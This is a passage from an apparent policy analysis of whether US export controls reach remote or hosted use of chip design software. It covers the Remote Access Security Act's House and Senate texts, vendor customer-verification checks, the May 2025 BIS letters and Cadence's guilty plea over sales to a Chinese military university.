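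Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting the SaaS industry grow rapidly without treating each customer interaction as a potential export. Users also had a stake, because shared computing can give businesses, universities and government agencies more flexibility at lower cost, as Villasenor wrote in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (2011).

These are good reasons not to change the general definition of an export, but much weaker reasons to reject a rule on a few kinds of chip design software. The three main vendors already issue accounts to their customers and keep records of use, so checking those customers against a license requirement would be a much smaller burden than checking every user of every American website.

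Companies also argue that customers would move to foreign providers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) made a similar argument about BIS's Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to certain companies owned by listed ones. It said broad controls imposed by the United States alone could block legitimate trade and weaken American companies against foreign competitors. The same reasoning applies to hosted software where a foreign company sells a comparable service.

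How well this argument applies depends on the tool. A business that loses access to an American accounting program can find another one fairly easily. A Chinese company designing gate-all-around chips has far fewer choices, because Chinese vendors are far behind, according to Richardson and Aarne. Moving to a foreign cloud company wouldn't necessarily help, because an American tool remains subject to the EAR wherever it runs. Lost sales could still hurt American vendors and give Chinese ones more customers. But the easiest tools to replace are those for older chips, and many of those tools need no license for China anyway.

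### The objection that the user gets the whole benefit

Critics of this view say it focuses on where the program is and ignores what it does for the user. Export Law Blog made this point in 2014, calling BIS's approach "literalist". A remote user can work as if the program were installed locally, except perhaps for a slight delay. BIS controls 3D006 tools because they help people design advanced chips, and the team in Shanghai ends up with an advanced chip design whether or not it gets a copy of the tool. The critics add that BIS developed its position for general computing, years before it created the controls on gate-all-around design software.

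The point about general computing is fair for 2009 but less so for 2014, when BIS knew that it was dealing with controlled software and users to whom it restricted exports. The cases still differ, because the encryption controls already allowed exports to many private users, so the 2014 opinion affected a fairly small group, whereas 3D006 requires a license for China generally. Hosted use could therefore undermine the design software control much more. That is a reason to change the rule, but it doesn't show that the vendor transmitted the program.

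Defenders can also say that export controls have never covered every benefit a foreign company gets from an American product. Suppose the company in Shanghai hired a design firm in Oregon to do the work. The firm would use the restricted tool and send back a layout, which the EAR would treat as a separate item with its own classification. The company would get the chip design without anyone exporting the tool. Remote use gives the company more, because its own engineers direct the work and gain experience with the tool, but the company still doesn't receive the tool itself.

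The last reply is that Congress should decide whether to close the gap. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, partly agree. Latham & Watkins quotes Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, as saying that BIS has no authority to require a license when someone trains AI models on advanced chips remotely. If he is right, BIS can't solve the equivalent problem for design software by reinterpreting the word "export".

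McCormick's statement is evidence of how the bill's supporters see the law, but it isn't a legal ruling, and he was talking about chips. According to the EAR, part 734 describes how far BIS has used its authority and doesn't define the limits of it. BIS might therefore be able to regulate more than it has so far, although companies could challenge new rules in court.

BIS has already restricted some remote use without redefining exports. According to Wiley, the November 2026 rule requires a license to export advanced chips when a party knows that the chips will go into a data center providing large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The license requirement applies to the shipment of the chips, not to the customer's remote use of them. BIS could take a similar approach to a design tool that a vendor wants to install in Malaysia, but not to one that stays in Oregon, because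 nothing is shipped abroad.

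## The case for extending export law to remote access

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would let BIS require a license when someone uses an item over a network, even if the item never moves. The House passed its version in January 2026, and a much narrower version went to a Senate committee. The sponsors of both were thinking mainly of AI chips. But the House version would also let BIS regulate almost any hosted design tool, while the Senate version would probably not cover tools that vendors run as SaaS.

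### Renting what a company can't buy

Supporters of the bill argue from the purpose of export controls. The United States restricts advanced chips and design tools to keep certain people from using them, but those people can still use them on someone else's server. Representative Bill Huizenga said in the House debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer made the same point about a separate bill on voluntary reporting by cloud companies, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

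The argument for extending export law to remote access applies well to the controls on design software, because a team in Shanghai can design the same chip with a hosted tool as with its own copy.

A control still has some value even if people can avoid it by renting, because a customer who rents a design tool never has a copy to keep or pass on. Representative Gabe Amo, who supports the bill, told the House that China and Russia had worked hard to get around the controls, and he took this as a sign that the controls were working. Renting weakens a control more when the aim is to deny a capability than when it is to stop people from copying or studying the item. The controls on design software are mostly meant to deny a capability.

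Supporters also have a legal argument. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, notes that the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the government authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers but does not explicitly address remote access. This claim is more cautious and easier to defend than McCormick's own statement that BIS has no authority to require a license for such use.

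The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the government control some activities of Americans as well as exports, such as support for missile programs or foreign intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security could use that power to stop an American vendor from helping a foreign intelligence service design chips, even if the vendor exported nothing. But it is hard to see how the same power could cover helping an ordinary company design a phone processor. The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap by adding remote access to what the government may control under ECRA.

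### The evidence that restricted users rent

The public evidence is about computing power. In 2024 Reuters reported that, according to Chinese tender documents, at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services. Tenders are good evidence of demand, but on their own they don't show what the buyers received or how they used it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that rented computing could raise China's access to advanced AI computing by at least 60 percent in 2026. It bases this on reports that Chinese customers could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If that is a 60 percent increase, China would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources.

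BIS has long held that the rental itself is not an export, so these figures don't count violations. That helps the sponsors' case, since they object to what the law permits. But the estimate can't show how much of the computing went to military or intelligence work, and most of the demand could well be commercial.

None of this evidence concerns hosted design software. There is no case of a restricted company using a hosted design tool in the House debate, the announcement from McCormick's office, or the IAPS brief. Lawler, who wrote the House bill, mentioned China's efforts to develop its own chips, but nobody in the debate mentioned design software. Anyone who cites these sources in favor of regulating hosted EDA is therefore arguing by analogy with AI chips.

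### Whether the same thing would happen with design tools

The analogy is partly right. The law treats both kinds of use in much the same way, and a company that can't buy a tool controlled under 3D006 has an obvious reason to rent one. But the analogy is limited for several reasons.

Computing power is interchangeable, and many companies sell or resell it. A Chinese institution that can't get an account with one provider can go to another or use an intermediary, and the provider often doesn't know what the customer is running. Advanced design tools, by contrast, come mainly from three vendors, which issue accounts and meter use. To rent a 3D006 tool secretly, a restricted company would probably need a front company with a believable chip project, and the front company would need a PDK license from a foundry to produce a usable layout. This is possible, particularly as Synopsys doesn't commit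 to confirming who is behind an account, but it takes more work than renting servers.

Restricted companies also have other ways to get design software. An AI chip is a physical object, so a company that can't buy one has to smuggle it, rent it or find a substitute. A company that can't renew a design tool, however, still has its old copy and can try to bypass the license key. A pirated copy comes with no updates or support, but it doesn't require the company to log in to an American server every day.

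Using such a server means putting an unfinished chip design on a system run by an American company. A company with military ties would probably be reluctant to do this, because the vendor could cut it off mid-project and the US government could demand the vendor's records. Companies that rent AI chips evidently accept similar risks, so these risks may reduce demand for hosted tools without eliminating it.

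The most likely users are companies like the one in the Shanghai example, which is not on the Entity List and could open an account in its own name. It would have no reason to hide, because BIS's advisory opinions generally allow such use. A search for evasion would therefore miss much of the relevant use. Vendors' records would be more informative, because they could show how many customers in China use hosted versions of tools that the vendors would need a license to send them.

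Even without known cases, Congress could reasonably close a gap that a restricted company could easily use later. Governments often write export controls before the harm occurs. Supporters can show that the need is urgent for AI computing, but that doesn't necessarily make it urgent for design software.

### The House and Senate texts

Both versions would give BIS the power to regulate remote access, but neither would itself require a license, and BIS would still have to write the rules. How much BIS could regulate depends on the definition of remote access, which is much narrower in the Senate bill, introduced by McCormick as the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), than in the House bill.

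| | House version (H.R. 2683) | Senate version (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA, including EAR99 items | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Only IaaS, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people linked to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
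| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Required knowledge | Access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | No requirement in the definition |
| Required risk | The Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | The Secretary determines that use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" to either one "through the use of software" |
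| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The House version covers British engineers as well as Chinese ones. It also covers foreign nationals inside the United States if they are in a different location from the server. BIS could require a license for a Chinese engineer in California to log in to a design tool hosted in Oregon. This would be a considerable change, because the deemed export rule excludes object code.

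The Senate version lists fewer countries than Country Group D:5, but it covers more than the people who live in them. It includes any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid it by logging in from a subsidiary in Singapore. It also includes companies located in a listed country, which would seem to cover an American chip company's subsidiary in Shanghai.

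The House wording on knowledge is odd because it describes the foreign person's access, not the vendor's conduct in providing it. Under a literal reading, a user who was not even negligent would not have had "remote access". The bill leaves the standard for criminal penalties unchanged, so the word "negligent" should matter mainly for BIS's civil cases. A vendor would still be wise to take it as a warning against ignoring suspicious accounts.

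The difference in the required risk may be more important for design software. Under the House version, the Secretary could probably justify a rule on gate-all-around tools by repeating the reasons BIS gave for 3D006 in 2022. Under the Senate version, use of the item must already have demonstrated the risk. Its examples are training dangerous AI models, gaining access to offensive cyber tools, and conducting surveillance that undermines human rights. These examples aren't exhaustive, but none resembles designing a phone processor.

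To cover design tools under the Senate version, a Secretary might point to a Chinese military chip designed with restricted American software. The text requires a demonstrated risk from the use of the item but doesn't say that the use must have been remote, so a case involving a local copy might be enough.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, gave House members a description of the bill that didn't match its text. He said that it defined remote access as access by persons of concern from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and then gave three examples of dangerous use. The four countries and the examples come from the Senate version and aren't in the House bill. The mismatch doesn't change what the House bill would do as law, but it makes the large majority for the bill weak evidence that members wanted power over every foreign user of every American item.

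### What each version would do to hosted design tools

The House version would cover the Shanghai example because the design tool is subject to US jurisdiction and the engineers are foreign persons who use it through a network connection. BIS could require the vendor to get a license before letting them log in, whether the servers were in Oregon or Malaysia. Baker McKenzie, in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, also reads the House bill as covering SaaS and says BIS could bring cases against American and foreign companies that broke the resulting rules.

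The House version would also cover EAR99 tools, which are not on the Commerce Control List. BIS could therefore extend the Entity List's license requirements to hosted use and stop Huawei from logging in to a simple circuit simulator. It could not do this under the Senate version, which would cover only items on the Commerce Control List.

The result under the Senate version also depends on the hosting arrangement. With vendor-run SaaS, the team in Shanghai uses a finished application, not IaaS. The vendor may well rent IaaS servers from a cloud company, so BIS could argue that the team reaches the design tool "through" a cloud infrastructure service. That argument looks weak because the vendor, not the team, is the customer of that service.

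The Senate version could apply if a Chinese company rented the servers itself. Many ordinary servers are on the Commerce Control List, under lightly controlled entries, but the Secretary would first have to determine that their use had demonstrated a serious risk, which would be hard to show for general-purpose machines without AI chips. The Senate version could also apply to a 3D006 tool that the company had installed on the servers. But someone would already have had to deliver the program, and usually a key, so the existing rules on exports and reexports would apply first.

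Managed design chambers are harder to classify. A chamber is close to SaaS if engineers can run only the tools the vendor has installed, but it starts to resemble IaaS if they can install their own programs. A vendor could therefore stay outside the law's scope by restricting what its customers install, even though this would hardly change how much the tools helped them design chips.

If an American company has its own servers in Oregon and a subsidiary in Shanghai, the House version would let BIS regulate the subsidiary's logins. Under the Senate version, the subsidiary is probably a person of concern, but the bill might not cover its logins because the company isn't renting infrastructure from anyone. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology recognizes private clouds that an organization runs for itself, so a large company's internal system could conceivably count as IaaS.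 BIS would have to clarify this before companies could rely on either interpretation.

So the Senate version would mostly miss the arrangement that gives a vendor the most control over the tool, and would apply more readily where the customer already has a copy. That makes little sense for design software, but the sponsors don't seem to have had design software in mind. IaaS is a natural place to start for AI chips, since a company can train a model on rented servers.

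### How broad the law should be

IAPS describes two choices about a law's scope. The law could cover AI computing alone, the whole Commerce Control List, or everything subject to the EAR. It could also apply only to IaaS or extend to PaaS and SaaS. IAPS recommends keeping the Senate's limit to the control list and adding PaaS, because a company that couldn't rent bare servers could still train the same model on a managed platform. Its proposed wording expressly includes managed services for developing, training, fine-tuning or operating an AI model.

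If Congress limited the bill to AI computing, it wouldn't cover design software. Adding PaaS would bring in little of that software, because the customer of a hosted design tool doesn't supply the application. Some chambers might fall under the wider definition, but ordinary vendor-run SaaS would not.

IAPS nevertheless says that RASA could affect how BIS interprets its authority over remote access to other items, such as EDA software. It doesn't explain how, and the effect could go in either direction. BIS might feel freer to reconsider its advisory opinions once Congress had accepted that remote use can require a license. But if the law covered IaaS and PaaS but not SaaS, EDA vendors would certainly argue that Congress had deliberately left hosted applications alone, and a court might agree. The Senate version could then leave BIS with a weaker claim to regulate hosted design tools than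 it has now.

A dispute over AI models shows why the treatment of SaaS matters. According to IAPS, the Secretary of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls against military-intelligence users and uses. Whether the letter covered remote users who never received the model files was unclear, but Anthropic shut off access anyway.

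A hosted design tool is in a similar position, because the customer uses the program without receiving it. BIS sent letters to EDA vendors in May 2025, and a vendor that received a similar letter about hosted access might comply even if it doubted that BIS had the authority. IAPS argues that Congress could use RASA to state what BIS can and cannot control through SaaS, so that the government relies less on powers that don't fit the problem. That seems right for design software as well, since a clear statutory power with limits would be better for vendors than a letter whose scope they have to guess.

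The objection to the House version is that it has few limits. IAPS warns that an overly broad bill could give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software services. The Secretary would need to find only that use of an item could pose a serious risk, and ECRA already exempts BIS from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. The House bill does require the Secretary to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules and their economic effects, but it states that their approval isn't necessary.

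Crowell & Moring warns in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' export compliance, which they have built around BIS's current view. The firm expects them to need more customer checks and better transaction records. The burden would depend on the rules BIS wrote. A rule on 3D006 tools would affect a handful of vendors, but the House bill would allow much wider rules without another vote in Congress.

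The Senate version has more safeguards. Besides the ten-year limit, it would require the Secretary to tell Congress how planned rules might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies. The Secretary would also have to hear from the public and then, within a year of enactment, publish a report on issues including compliance costs, privacy and licensing delays. Congress could add all of these safeguards to a bill that covered SaaS.

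A law meant to cover hosted design tools could be narrower than the House version. It would need to cover listed software, access over any network, and users in the countries for which the software needs a license. In 2024, the U.S. Congress had an earlier version, H.R. 8152, that was fairly close to this. It covered only items on the Commerce Control List, but it applied to any network connection and to use of "the functions of the item" where such use may pose a serious risk. Although it included every foreign person, which is broader than necessary, it would suit hosted design software better than either of the current versions because it would cover a vendor's SaaS tool without also covering EAR99 payroll programs.

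### The bill's progress through Congress

The House passed H.R. 8152 in 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House*, one of the bill's aims was to keep Chinese customers from developing AI language models on cloud companies' advanced American chips. The Senate didn't pass it before that Congress ended, so supporters had to reintroduce it.

In 2025 McCormick and Senator Ron Wyden tried to attach RASA to the fiscal 2026 defense bill, as Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* reports. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that might not get a vote alone. The attempt failed, and on 17 December 2025 the two senators introduced S. 3519 with Tom Cotton and Chris Coons. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs.

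The House bill advanced more quickly. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 2683 by 51 votes to 0, and the House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Nobody spoke against it in the floor debate. The bill then needed the Senate's approval, and because the two versions differed, the chambers would have to agree on a common text.

Supporters turned to the defense bill again in the summer. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, asked congressional leaders to include five measures in the bill for fiscal 2027. In the accompanying press release, FDD Action (2026) listed remote cloud access among the ways China was trying to close the gap in AI. In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Lawler proposed adding the whole House version of RASA and a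 yearly report on the Chinese military's use of AI to the bill.

Lawler's amendment doesn't seem to have reached the House floor. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments to the defense bill largely alphabetically by sponsor, with no entry for Lawler between Langworthy and Lee. The House passed the bill in July, according to the Office of the Speaker's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

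The Senate seemed more interested in other export measures. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Banks's office, a package of Senate amendments would include the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. RASA was not among these three, which the report called the top priorities of lawmakers who wanted to limit China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. American Compass, a conservative think tank, joined two other groups in asking House leaders to keep stronger chip controls in the final bill.

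The two chambers were still reconciling their defense bills in early October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) urged them to agree on a final text. The bill was evidently still unfinished on 17 November, when *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) called for one that wouldn't harm the AI chip industry. By then, BIS had issued its own rule on remote access to advanced chips. That rule gives Congress somewhat less reason to act quickly on chips, but it doesn't provide the general power that RASA would. If Congress doesn't pass RASA, alone or as part of another bill, before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

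## The case that hosting makes design software easier to control

When a customer in Shanghai installs a design tool on its own machines, the vendor learns only what the license system reports back. If the vendor hosts the tool, the customer has to log in to the vendor's system for every session. The vendor can then record who logged in and which jobs they ran, and it can close the account the same day. Some analysts think hosting could be a better way to enforce export controls, though the sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) regard remote use mainly as a way around them.

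### The proposal to sell through the cloud

Richardson and Aarne came to this idea by asking how Huawei had designed its 7-nanometer chip with American software while on the Entity List. Huawei could have cracked the license keys, as they say the chip company InnoGrit did with Synopsys's keys. It could have been using a multi-year license signed before the controls tightened. Or it could have obtained the tools through shell companies and other intermediaries, which they think is probably the most common way around the controls. Someone can set up a shell company in days, and the authorities can take years to shut it down.

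They consider cracking the least likely explanation. According to Chinese industry writers they cite, a foundry's PDK updates check the customer's software license, so a pirate soon can't keep up with the foundry's updates. An intermediary avoids this problem because its license is real. If it buys downloadable software, it can pass on both the program and the key, but with a hosted account it can pass on only the login, and the vendor can watch how people use it.

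Richardson and Aarne therefore discuss moving sales to the cloud and making vendors establish who their customers are, a duty known as know your customer (KYC). The vendor could then notice if several companies shared one license, or if a customer registered outside China did much of its work there. They would start with gate-all-around tools. When they wrote, Samsung was the only foundry with a working gate-all-around process, and it was struggling to attract customers, so vendors would have had few companies to check.

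That argument is weaker now. TSMC and Intel were also adopting the structure, according to Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). Few EDA customers design chips on the newest processes even now, because doing so is very expensive, but they include some of the vendors' largest customers, which have their own data centers and good reasons to keep unfinished designs there. Exempting everyone outside China would defeat the purpose, because an intermediary would probably set up in a third country. A more practical rule might let established companies keep downloading the tools and limit newer or less familiar ones to a hosted version.

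Vendors also have some control over downloaded tools through license keys and usage reports. But a host can stop a customer's work immediately instead of waiting for a key to expire, and it doesn't depend on software that the customer might tamper with.

The proposal has a legal gap because, under BIS's advisory opinions, the team in Shanghai can generally already use a hosted 3D006 tool without a license. If vendors stopped offering downloads and the law stayed the same, there would be no copies to smuggle, but an unlisted Chinese company could still open an account in its own name. The vendor would have no legal duty to turn that company away, even after identifying it correctly. Hosting can therefore enforce a restriction on users only if one exists, and RASA would allow BIS to create one.

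### What a vendor could check

The vendor needs different information for different restrictions. To comply with a rule on 3D006 tools, it would mainly need to know whether the engineers or their employer were in China. To comply with Entity List restrictions, it would need to know whether a listed organization was behind the account, wherever the engineers were.

A vendor would probably begin with ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for cloud companies, offers a possible standard. It counts anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a customer or exercises substantial control over it as a beneficial owner. This would catch a listed company's openly held subsidiary. But if five people hold 20 percent each, none of them reaches the threshold, and the vendor has to work out who controls the customer.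 An owner can also use a nominee, who signs the papers but follows the owner's instructions. Forged identity documents are another problem, especially if the vendor never meets the customer.

Payments can reveal a careless front company. If a new company with five employees spends millions of dollars on advanced tools, the vendor can ask where the money came from. It can also check that the names on the bank account and the contract match. But an intermediary can pay from its own account and collect the money from the real user separately, so the vendor would see an ordinary payment from its customer.

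The vendor can also check where people log in from. An IP address usually reveals the country, but a virtual private network (VPN) replaces it with the address of a server elsewhere. Blocking all VPNs isn't realistic because many companies route their own staff through one. A delay in the session can suggest that a VPN is hiding the user's location. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, and signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. A detour from Shanghai through Singapore therefore adds at least 38 milliseconds to each round trip, though a poor office connection can add as much.

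An engineer in Shanghai can avoid even that test by taking remote control of a computer in a Singapore office and opening the design tool from there. The vendor sees a real machine in Singapore with a normal delay. Working hours wouldn't reveal the engineer's location either, because the two cities share a time zone.

Usage records are harder to fake over a long project. A hosted service can count sessions, licenses and computing hours, so the vendor might notice an account for five engineers with the usage of forty, or the same credentials in use in two cities. But computing normally rises before tape-out, so a sudden increase is weak evidence of misuse. A real design firm working secretly for a restricted company would produce normal records. To detect that, the vendor might have to examine the design, which its customers would strongly resist.

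The most useful check may be on the target process. Engineers need a PDK to produce a layout, so the host can tell which foundry and process they are designing for. The host can then ask the foundry whether it has licensed the PDK to this customer. The foundry has its own reasons to be careful, including due diligence duties on advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule tightens those duties. But engineers can do months of RTL design and simulation before they load a PDK. The process also reveals little about the chip's purpose, because a foundry can make a phone processor and a military one on the same production line.

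A well-prepared intermediary could pass all of these checks. Richardson and Aarne mention that Huawei tried and failed to share EDA licenses through joint development with STMicroelectronics, a large European chipmaker. A partner like that has real owners, engineers and foundry contracts. An industry expert told them that cloud sales would not prevent evasion without further measures such as on-site audits. An auditor could check whether the customer's engineers exist and know anything about the chip they are supposedly designing.

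These checks would still make evasion harder, since a shell company would have trouble imitating a design team for two years. If BIS required a license for hosted 3D006 tools, a simple identity check would stop most companies like the one in the Shanghai example, unless they were willing to start breaking the law.

### Rules that would make companies identify their customers

In 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to collect their customers' locations, and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, concluded that restrictions on cloud services would probably be ineffective without one. BIS could restrict what Americans knowingly do for customers in China, but a provider would be liable only if BIS later discovered that the provider had known the customer was there. Such a rule gives providers little reason to ask where their customers are, although the EAR count deliberate ignorance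 as knowledge.

The January 2024 proposal would have required American IaaS providers to run a customer identification program and collect at least each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. Providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their foreign owners, using any methods that gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would also have had to set out when they would refuse, monitor more closely or close an account if they couldn't verify the customer, and to make their foreign resellers run similar programs.

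Most hosted design tools would probably have fallen outside the proposal. It defined IaaS as a service on which the customer can deploy and run software that is "not predefined". In vendor-run SaaS, the vendor chooses and installs the tools, so customers generally can't do this. Some commenters on an earlier notice had asked the Commerce Department for a narrow definition that would exclude SaaS providers.

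A vendor couldn't be completely sure, though, because the definition included managed services and BIS called it expansive. Chip engineers routinely write scripts to control their tools, and some hosted environments come with a general-purpose desktop. Managed design chambers would have been as hard to classify under this definition as under the Senate version of RASA.

The cloud company supplying the servers would not fill the gap. If Synopsys rents servers from Amazon and runs a tool on them for the team in Shanghai, Amazon would record its customer as Synopsys, an American company. Nobody would have to identify the team unless Synopsys was reselling the infrastructure itself. If the company in Shanghai rented the servers directly, the provider would have to identify it but might not know that it was running design software. The proposal also did not treat a foreign subsidiary of an American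 cloud company, such as one in Malaysia, as an American provider.

The proposal also had a different purpose. BIS wanted to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, and to learn when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help such hackers. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) points out that the rules would not be part of the EAR. They would have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts linked to malicious cyber activity. Designing a phone processor isn't malicious cyber activity, so a provider could have verified the team in Shanghai and then served it as before.

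Some commenters on the earlier notice said that capable hackers would get past the identity checks, and others expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. These objections are more persuasive for rented servers than for advanced design tools, because a hacker needs an account only briefly and has many providers to choose from, while a chip designer needs one of a few tools for months or years.

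The proposal has not become law, as far as the public record shows. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the provisions on AI training and foreign resellers. The duty to identify direct customers rested on a 2021 order, so BIS could still revive that part.

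The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a weaker measure drafted in January, would have made IaaS providers verify their foreign customers and report users linked to certain foreign entities to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 30 June as H.R. 9546, would instead let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, current law generally stops companies from giving the government customers' content or records, so a company that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk.

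In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said the bill would require cloud platforms to verify their users' identities. That describes the stronger January draft better than the voluntary bill. The House referred H.R. 9546 to its Judiciary Committee. Like RASA, it will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it.

The Cloud Security Act might protect an EDA vendor that reports a customer, if the vendor's hosted service counts as cloud computing under the bill. A vendor may be able to get much of the same protection by asking customers to consent to such reports in their contracts. Neither approach would require the vendor to look for misuse. BIS's own opinions also allow the team in Shanghai to use a hosted tool, so it is unclear what the vendor would report.

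### What stopped in May 2025

The BIS letters of May 2025 gave the three main vendors a sudden reason to restrict their Chinese customers. BIS told Cadence on 23 May that it needed a license to export certain design software and technology to China. Caixin Global reported that by 29 May a source at a Chinese chip company could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens' Calibre. Synopsys's software was still accessible that day, when the company announced that it had also received a letter. Sources also told Caixin that several vendors had suspended updates.

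Existing licenses continued to work, according to an AI-generated summary that accompanies the Caixin article. The summary is weak evidence by itself, but the claim is plausible because blocking a download page doesn't affect a customer's existing key. BIS withdrew the letters in July, after about six weeks. A company that had renewed a one-year license in April could have kept using its existing tools throughout. It would have had more trouble if it needed a new version, or a fix for a fault that was delaying its project.

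Hosted accounts would have been the best test of the argument for hosting, since a vendor could have closed them in minutes. It is unclear whether the vendors closed any, though their account records for those six weeks would show this. Given BIS's view of hosted use, a letter requiring a license for exports would not clearly have obliged them to close accounts. A cautious vendor might have done so anyway, while another might have offered hosting to customers who could no longer download the software. A vendor can also withdraw technical support immediately, but answering a customer's question is an export only if the answer contains controlled technology or software.

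The episode also gives Chinese companies a reason to avoid hosting, because they saw a few letters from Washington cut off downloads within days. Anyone with a local copy could keep working, but a hosted customer might have lost both the tool and access to its own design files. If the United States made hosting the only option, some companies would keep old versions for as long as possible or buy less capable Chinese tools, and the United States could not control them by cutting off a service they no longer depended on.

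### Whether vendors would turn away a good customer

The argument for hosting depends on vendors acting on what they see, and the Cadence case gives reason to doubt that they will. In July 2025 the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by supplying the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is led by China's Central Military Commission. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons simulations.

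The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), which Cadence accepts as accurate, describes at least 56 unlawful exports between 2015 and 2020, worth about $45.3 million. The customer on paper was the Central South CAD Center. Cadence's database listed the center's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, and the university's campus had an address at 54 Deya Road. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary installed hardware on the campus and emailed license keys to university addresses. University staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals.

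Some employees knew who the customer was and hid it from colleagues. Three months after the listing, the head of sales in China told staff to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. In January 2016 a sales executive told a professor at the university that future projects could use the CSCC name or any other. In 2019 a sales manager had a weekly email recalled and replaced with a version that didn't mention the Chinese military.

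Commissions probably played a part. In 2020, commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of that sales executive's pay, but less than 2 percent of the pay of three more senior employees, so commissions alone don't explain why those employees went along with it. Cadence had only one export control officer until 2019. That officer had emailed colleagues about the university's listing the day it happened, and had trained sales staff to report warning signs such as military links and prohibited addresses.

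The compliance staff found the problem in 2020, when they reviewed Chinese customers after BIS changed its rules on military users. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but Cadence's own files contained the university's email addresses and details of the hardware on its campus. Cadence ended the relationship that September. The company therefore had much of the information it needed for years before anyone outside the sales team connected it.

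Cadence's next decision is stronger evidence against the argument that better checks would be enough. It agreed to let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer with close links to the university. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal company with its own addresses, and obtained a signed assurance that its products would not support military items. But the head of CSCC had already written that CSCC was effectively Phytium, and the message had reached senior executives at Cadence. When employees prepared an inventory audit that December, they used the same university professor as the contact for both customers. Cadence supplied software and technology to Phytium until February 2021, the month BIS sent a subpoena, and put the account on hold at the end of March.

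Hosting would have given Cadence more evidence, such as regular logins from the campus. It would also have made the customer's activity visible to people outside the Chinese sales team, which might have led to an earlier review. But Cadence's technicians had visited the campus, so the local staff would not have learned anything new from another sign of the customer's location.

Under BIS's present view, hosting could have made some of this business legal. The software Cadence supplied included 3D991 and EAR99 tools, and Cadence broke the rules by exporting them to a listed university without a license. If the university had only used the same programs on a server in California, Cadence would apparently not have exported any software. Other rules, such as those on help for certain weapons programs, might still have applied. But a vendor can hardly enforce the Entity List through its hosted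 accounts if the list's license requirements don't cover hosted use.

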